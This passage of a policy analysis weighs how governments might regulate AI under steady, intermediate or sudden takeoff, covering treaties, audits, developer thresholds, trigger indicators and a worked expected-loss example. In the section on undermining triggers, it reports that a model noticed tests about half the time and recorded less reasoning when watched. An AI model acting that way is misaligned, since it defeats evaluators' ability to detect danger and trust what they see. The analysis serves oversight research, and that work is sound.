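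That estimate is one reason the plan doesn't last fifty years. Treaties also tend to break down, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. And better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on a few scattered machines that no inspector could find. The signatories therefore have to use the delay to make AI safe. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a decade spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Even this slower path leaves only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work, so it would need a far more radical labour policy than steady improvement.

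Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that verification could remove the need for trust. Each government would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Inspections also can't give a government a reason to stay in the deal once its leaders or relative power change. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many essential verification systems don't exist yet.

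Timing has also become a problem. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. If serious work began at the end of 2026, the technology would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028. But the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies slow down. If they are right, the two governments would first need a cruder restraint, such as the early slowdown Christiano wants or a temporary limit on the largest training runs.

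Some readers prefer slower plans. One commenter would let research on algorithms continue but heavily restrict the supply of chips, which might gain 15 to 30 years. The plan itself includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which one of the plan's writers concedes might be better than Plan A.

### Would existing measures act in time?

The European Union has the strongest legal powers now in force. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk and take the model off the European market. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists the Act among the documents that treat AI building new AI as a key concern. These powers suit steady improvement. In an intermediate transition, much depends on what the Commission learns before a model goes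 on sale. Chan and colleagues judge that current reporting rules, including the EU's code of practice, don't cover research inside companies well enough. In a discontinuous takeoff, the decisive model might never go on sale, in which case the power to take it off the market would be useless.

Illinois will require annual audits of leading AI developers from 2028. If models improve by 15 points a year, an auditor could still compare this year's safeguards with last year's, but at 60 points a year most of the previous audit would be obsolete. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is that AI will overtake human AI researchers before the first audit takes place. The law may help a little before the first audit, because companies will have to start keeping records that auditors can use, but it would not protect against a takeoff that begins and ends between two audits.

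Developers' own capability thresholds can work fastest, because the people who apply them see a model before anyone else does. According to The Korea Times, nine of twelve leading companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they share no common benchmark. Each company also decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold, as the disagreement over Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. A company may also change its threshold under pressure. Rodriguez points out that in 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In a discontinuous takeoff, a threshold would help only if the company tested the model during training and could stop it immediately.

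In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Under steady improvement, it could establish practices that later become law. In an intermediate transition, companies would be under the most pressure to break it when doing so became most profitable. In a sudden takeoff, it would help only if a company had already given its committee the power to stop a training run immediately.

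The new Congress could turn some of these promises into legal duties. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need about 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train stronger ones. That would remove one of the main obstacles Christiano sees to a later slowdown. There may also be enough support for mandatory incident reports and "kill switches", which would be most useful if progress accelerated or jumped.

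| | Steady improvement | Intermediate transition | Discontinuous takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must rules be ready? | Mostly after early harms, but sooner where people could lose the power to object | Before the acceleration, for use when measurements show it | Before the jump |
| Who must act? | Courts, sector regulators, labour ministries, parliaments | Developers, evaluators inside them, the American and Chinese governments | The project itself and governments with powers already in place |
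| What works? | Liability, sector rules, resilience, tax and labour policy | Reports on internal research, protection against theft, limits on pace, a verified deal | Isolated systems, immediate shutdown powers, a halt agreed earlier |
| What fails? | A general halt, licensing that entrenches a few companies | Laws begun after the acceleration, one company's pledge | Market pressure, liability, periodic audits |
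| EU powers over models | In time | In time only with better information from inside companies | Probably too late |
| Illinois audits | In time from 2028 | Probably too late | Too late |
| Developers' thresholds | In time, if outsiders check them | In time, if rivals accept the same ones | Only with tests and a working stop during training |
| White House accord | Useful but unenforceable | Unreliable under competition | Only if a board committee can stop training at once |

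## Choosing policy before the scenario is known

Nobody knows which scenario will come about, so a government can't simply pick the right column of that table. It can plan for the scenario it thinks most likely, choose measures that would do tolerably well in all of them, or prepare now and act when agreed warning signs appear.

### Three ways to decide

Planning for the most likely scenario lets officials concentrate their effort. A labour ministry has a limited budget, and a retraining programme designed for one pace of change will probably serve workers better than one designed for every pace. But the most likely scenario may have a less than even chance of occurring. If forecasters gave steady improvement a 40 per cent chance, an intermediate transition 35 and a discontinuous takeoff 25, a government that planned only for steady improvement would probably have prepared for the wrong scenario.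 The forecasts also have a poor record. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which forecasters on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance.

Policymakers don't have to agree on how likely each scenario is to choose a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future* tested 81 packages of incentives for and against automation in thousands of simulated futures. Officials can use results like these to look for a package that rarely ends badly, even if another does better on average. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar reasoning to national security. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its long-term options open, rather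 than try to win the race or slow it down.

The main weakness of this method is that its answer depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the analyst includes a hostile AI taking over in a weekend, almost no policy short of a halt passes the test, and a halt would be a major mistake under steady improvement. If the analyst leaves that future out, a policy may look safe only because it was not tested against it. Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, in which case officials still have to debate how likely each scenario is.

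A trigger policy postpones burdensome measures until there is evidence for them. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggest that concrete thresholds could help opposing camps compromise. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible gives up little by accepting limits that apply only if one begins. However, the evidence may come too late, as it probably would in a discontinuous takeoff.

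### A worked example

The losses in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Waiting leads to no loss under steady improvement but a loss of 100 in either fast scenario (an intermediate transition or a discontinuous takeoff). A trigger policy leads to a loss of 2 from preparation, plus 40 in an intermediate transition or 100 in a discontinuous takeoff. Early restriction leads to a loss of 15 in every scenario because it delays useful products, plus 20 in either fast scenario.

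| Total loss | Steady improvement | Intermediate transition | Discontinuous takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepare and act on triggers | 2 | 42 | 102 |
| Restrict early | 15 | 35 | 35 |

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an intermediate transition and a 5 per cent chance of a discontinuous takeoff. The expected losses are

triggers: 2 + 0.30 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 19,

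early restriction: 15 + 0.35 × 20 = 22,

waiting: 0.35 × 100 = 35.

If the chance of a discontinuous takeoff is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 24 with triggers, 23 with early restriction and 40 with waiting. Early restriction is the best choice when the chance is above 8.75 per cent, and triggers are best just below that.

An official who planned for the most likely scenario would wait, because steady improvement has a 65 per cent chance in the first case, but waiting has the highest expected loss. An official who wanted to minimise the worst possible loss would restrict early, even if the fast scenarios had a one-in-a-million chance. Nobody can estimate the probability of a discontinuous takeoff precisely enough to tell 5 per cent from 10. With these numbers that hardly matters, because choosing wrongly between triggers and early restriction raises the expected loss by at most 3 points,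 while waiting raises it by at least 13 points compared with either.

The result also depends on how well each policy works. At a 10 per cent chance of discontinuity, early restriction is the better choice only if it causes a loss of less than 16. At a 5 per cent chance, triggers lose their advantage if officials often miss the signs. If each missed intermediate transition causes a loss of 100 instead of 40, officials must catch more than five in six for triggers to remain the better choice. If each false alarm brought in the restrictions, with their full loss of 15, triggers would also stop being the better choice once false alarms occurred in more than about 31 per cent of steady futures.

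### What makes a trigger usable

A usable trigger is something that evaluators can measure, that covers what happens inside laboratories, that companies and their models can't easily game, and that leaves time to act. The last condition sets how far below the danger the trigger has to be:

trigger level = dangerous level − (fastest plausible pace × time needed to respond).

Suppose progress could reach 60 points a year on an index like Epoch's. If a regulator already has the necessary powers and needs three months to confirm a reading and act, the trigger has to be 15 points below the dangerous level. If officials must first notice the change and pass a law, which took 21 months in the earlier example, the trigger has to be 105 points below. If the dangerous level is 45 points above today's best model and progress has been 15 points a year, the best model would have reached that second trigger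 four years ago.

A wide margin also has drawbacks. If progress stays at 15 points a year, a 15-point margin triggers the restrictions a year before the danger arrives, nine months sooner than necessary. A single jump of 30 points would still exceed the margin.

Outsiders can't apply most triggers without the companies' help. METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic came largely from models the public had never used. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting by laboratories on how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much improvement comes from AI's own ideas.

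More data may not settle the argument. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants' assumptions about how AI research works differed so much that Toner and colleagues doubt new measurements would reconcile their views. Toner and colleagues also warn that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. Officials should therefore decide on the response when they set the threshold. If they wait for an indicator to move before deciding what it means, they will face the same disagreement with less time to resolve it.

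Both models and companies can undermine a trigger. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A trigger that depends on catching dangerous behaviour in tests might therefore never go off. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi expects risk reports to be easy to game, and complains that evaluators inside the laboratories haven't received the full employee-like access that the companies promised.

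Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. That is too pessimistic if a trigger needs to give only a rough warning, but every candidate measure has a serious gap. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has proposed using it for pacing, according to thezvi in *AI #196*.

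| Indicator | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Index of public models | Outsiders can calculate it | Misses models that companies keep to themselves |
| Time horizon | Has a natural unit, human working time | Unreliable above 16 hours with METR's current tasks |
| Pace of internal models | Can show acceleration before any release | Companies hold the data, and single scores are noisy |
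| Computing power for AI-directed experiments | Computers can log it automatically | Doesn't show whether the experiments succeed |
| Perplexity of base models | Changes gradually | Misses what models learn in later training |
| Serious incidents involving AI agents | Concrete and easy to understand | Companies may hide them, and the first may come too late |
| World output and employment | Developers can't easily fake them | May change long after the capability exists |

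A regulator could deal with these gaps by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. It might require a company to admit inspectors after a sharp rise in the computing power that AI directs, but limit the company's pace only if internal scores had also risen unusually fast for two quarters. IFP suggests that a company above the threshold should move staff and chips out of the riskiest research and into serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. The company would still use its computers, so the rule would cost less than a shutdown.

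Somebody also has to decide whether the threshold has been reached. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its share sale, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. A public trigger would need to give the decision to someone whose employer wouldn't lose money if the answer were yes.

### Whether the explosion debate matters

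The economist Noah Smith thinks the attention to an intelligence explosion is misplaced. He argued in his newsletter Noahpinion in November 2026 that pacing makes sense only if progress is steady. If some level of ability sets off an explosion, AI will reach it eventually. Halving the rate of progress would only move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, and preventing the explosion would take a complete halt. Smith believes frightened governments could slow AI down, but he doubts they could stop it, because every advance gives its owner too great a competitive advantage, as Vinge argued in 1993.

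Smith doesn't expect the extra years to make an explosion safe either. Alignment research might keep up with steady progress, but a sudden acceleration would outpace it, and the superintelligence would then determine its own alignment. He also doubts that an explosion would be clearly more dangerous than what is already happening. In about three years AI went from struggling with addition to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and nobody calls that an explosion. He thinks that at this rate AI will surpass people in most fields fairly soon anyway.

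Smith is too quick to dismiss five years. At the pace assumed above, that is almost three times as long as it would take to notice a danger and pass a law. He had himself written in August, in his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, that a slowdown could conceivably allow time for alignment research and better security around biological laboratories. Better laboratory security would make his greatest fear, a virus designed with AI, less likely whether or not an intelligence explosion came later.

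The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. As an invented example, suppose an intelligence explosion today would have a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and each year of preparation removed a tenth of the remaining risk. Five years of preparation would reduce the chance to about 12 per cent, but it would stay at 20 per cent if nobody used the time. Convergence Analysis makes a related point about strategies that only keep the risk low, since a 1 per cent risk every year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century.

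Pacing could also continue after the explosion began. In Davidson's models, the acceleration takes months and runs on a company's computers, so people could still intervene after the threshold, which Smith treats as impossible. A rule requiring testing between one model and the next would slow the explosion as well as the progress leading up to it. IFP's version of pacing would allow AI to improve much faster than it does today, but would try to prevent an advance like Claude Mythos Preview from happening every day. This reply to Smith fails if the explosion takes a weekend or happens in a country that hasn't accepted the rule, so his doubts about enforcement are a stronger objection than his arithmetic.

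His last point supports preparation more than indifference. If steady progress will soon produce superhuman AI too, governments have reason to start on the cheaper measures before the debate ends. The debate still matters for expensive measures, because in the worked example, moving 5 percentage points of probability from steady improvement to a discontinuous takeoff changed the best policy. thezvi reasonably proposes that a plan should hold up whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. He has yet to see one that makes a good outcome likely if it does.

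### Acting early and acting too early

The case for acting early is that a legislature can repeal a restriction on AI that came too soon, but may not get another chance if it acts too late in a fast scenario. It may also not realize that it is late. Toner and colleagues describe a future in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company that developed them.

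Repeal is harder in practice than this argument suggests. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2026, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, complained that society was relying on faith in the laboratories. Yet he opposed imposing safety and security standards at that time because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. By November he worried that fear of self-improvement would lead governments to ban progress in important fields such as biomedicine.

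Early rules can also protect companies already in the lead. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion and 40 per cent from one with sales of $50 million. The larger company may then lobby to keep the rule. In the worked example, early restriction beats triggers by only one point when the chance of discontinuity is 10 per cent, so even a small harm to competition would make triggers the better choice.

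However, waiting doesn't guarantee better rules, because a law rushed through after a crisis may be worse than one written calmly years earlier. IFP fears that if serious harm occurs before rules are in place, politicians under public pressure will adopt crude measures, such as the ban on AI data centres that some have already proposed.

The case for acting before the scenario is known is stronger for some measures than for others. Inspectors take time to train, and a company can't improvise a reliable way to shut down thousands of AI agents during an emergency, so there is a strong case for starting on both now. The case for writing detailed technical standards now is weaker, because next year's models may make them obsolete. Legislators can limit the damage from a mistaken rule by applying it only to the largest developers and having it expire unless they vote to keep it.

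### How planners test policies

Testing a policy against a few scenarios, such as the Government Office for Science's five, is practical, but the work grows quickly with the number of uncertainties. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law whose variables produced 486 combinations. The researchers examined each variable separately, which was manageable but could miss dangers that arise only from two variables in combination. Another team had 14 uncertainties, with more than 15 million combinations, and used a survey of experts to reduce them to four scenarios. The quality of those scenarios therefore depends on the quality of the experts' forecasts.

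The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) uses a much simpler scheme of three "projections" for the next 36 months, which differ only in how fast AI improves. As of 6 August 2026, the institute gave a 5 per cent chance to a plateau, 50 per cent to continued progress at the recent pace, and 45 per cent to accelerated progress.

The institute produced these figures through what it calls structured judgment, without a formula. Its staff considered four drivers: new designs and training methods, the reliability of AI agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. They treated automated research as the factor most likely to decide between continued and accelerated progress. They also gave weight to public predictions by the heads of AI companies, who have an interest in sounding confident. Planning for the most likely projection alone would make little sense,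 since the second most likely is only five points behind.

The institute then matched 33 measures to the projections. It lists 20 as worthwhile in all three, including mandatory monitoring of AI progress, retraining, and a way for people to prove online that they are human. Another eight are for the two faster projections, which have a combined chance of 95 per cent. These include preparations for AI-run cyberattacks and international coordination on safety. The remaining five, such as emergency taxes in case revenue from wages collapses, are for accelerated progress alone.

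The percentages show how likely a measure is to be needed, not how much it is worth. A measure with a 45 per cent chance of preventing a loss of 100 is worth more than one that is certain to prevent a loss of 5. The institute partly allows for this by also ranking measures by urgency. It places rapid intervention mechanisms, which only the accelerated projection requires, ahead of ten measures that are useful in every projection. This is sensible because such mechanisms have to exist before the acceleration starts. But the accelerated projection includes both compounding gains and possible sudden jumps, so a plan that passes a test against it could still fail in a discontinuous takeoff.

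appliedAI Institute also lists events that would make it reconsider its probabilities. One is a METR time horizon above 24 hours, which METR can't measure reliably at present. Another is several laboratories reporting that AI writes most of their code, which Sarma and colleagues found had already happened by October. A third is documented evidence of AI substantially improving AI, and METR's November findings look much like that. After such an event, the institute aims to review the evidence within two weeks and to publish an update if a probability changes by more than five points. Two weeks is quick for a planning body. These triggers only change a forecast, though, and a government would still have to attach a policy to each one.

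### Measures that several camps accept

Fist and Khan tried to find policies that nobody would much regret, and published 23 recommendations through Noahpinion and IFP. Each recommendation has to address serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if research automation turns out to be harmless. It also must not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

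Reporting has perhaps the widest support. Narayanan and Kapoor want incident reports and whistleblower protection because they expect ordinary harms, and Chan and colleagues want to know what is happening inside companies because they fear an intelligence explosion. Wiblin sees signs that both measures could win large majorities in the new Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models that only their own staff use. Fist and Khan want companies to publish the science behind their models voluntarily but would not force them to. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports existing state transparency laws but calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient".

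Protecting models from theft also appeals to people who agree on little else. It preserves a company's investment under steady improvement and makes a later slowdown possible if progress accelerates. Better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics would be useful even if AI stopped improving, as would more expertise in government. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, to have at least $84 million a year.

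Research on verification is a smaller commitment than the treaties it could support. IFP proposes prizes for new monitoring methods and a data centre built so that outsiders can check how it is used. Supporters of an international slowdown need this technology, and sceptics can accept it as insurance. Export controls are more contentious. IFP wants to tighten them to give the United States more time to manage the risks, and Wiblin thinks they would strengthen the US position in negotiations, but China may see them as a reason not to negotiate.

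Ball opposes much of the case for pacing, but he supports laws to keep people in practical control of how AI companies develop their models. Many who want a slowdown would accept that as a minimum, which suggests another point of agreement. They would still disagree about who may order a company to stop and on what evidence. In the worked example, the trigger policy's 2 points cover roughly reporting, research and better defences. These measures would do little to reduce the loss of 100 in a discontinuous takeoff unless somebody already had the authority, and a working switch, to stop the project where the takeoff began.
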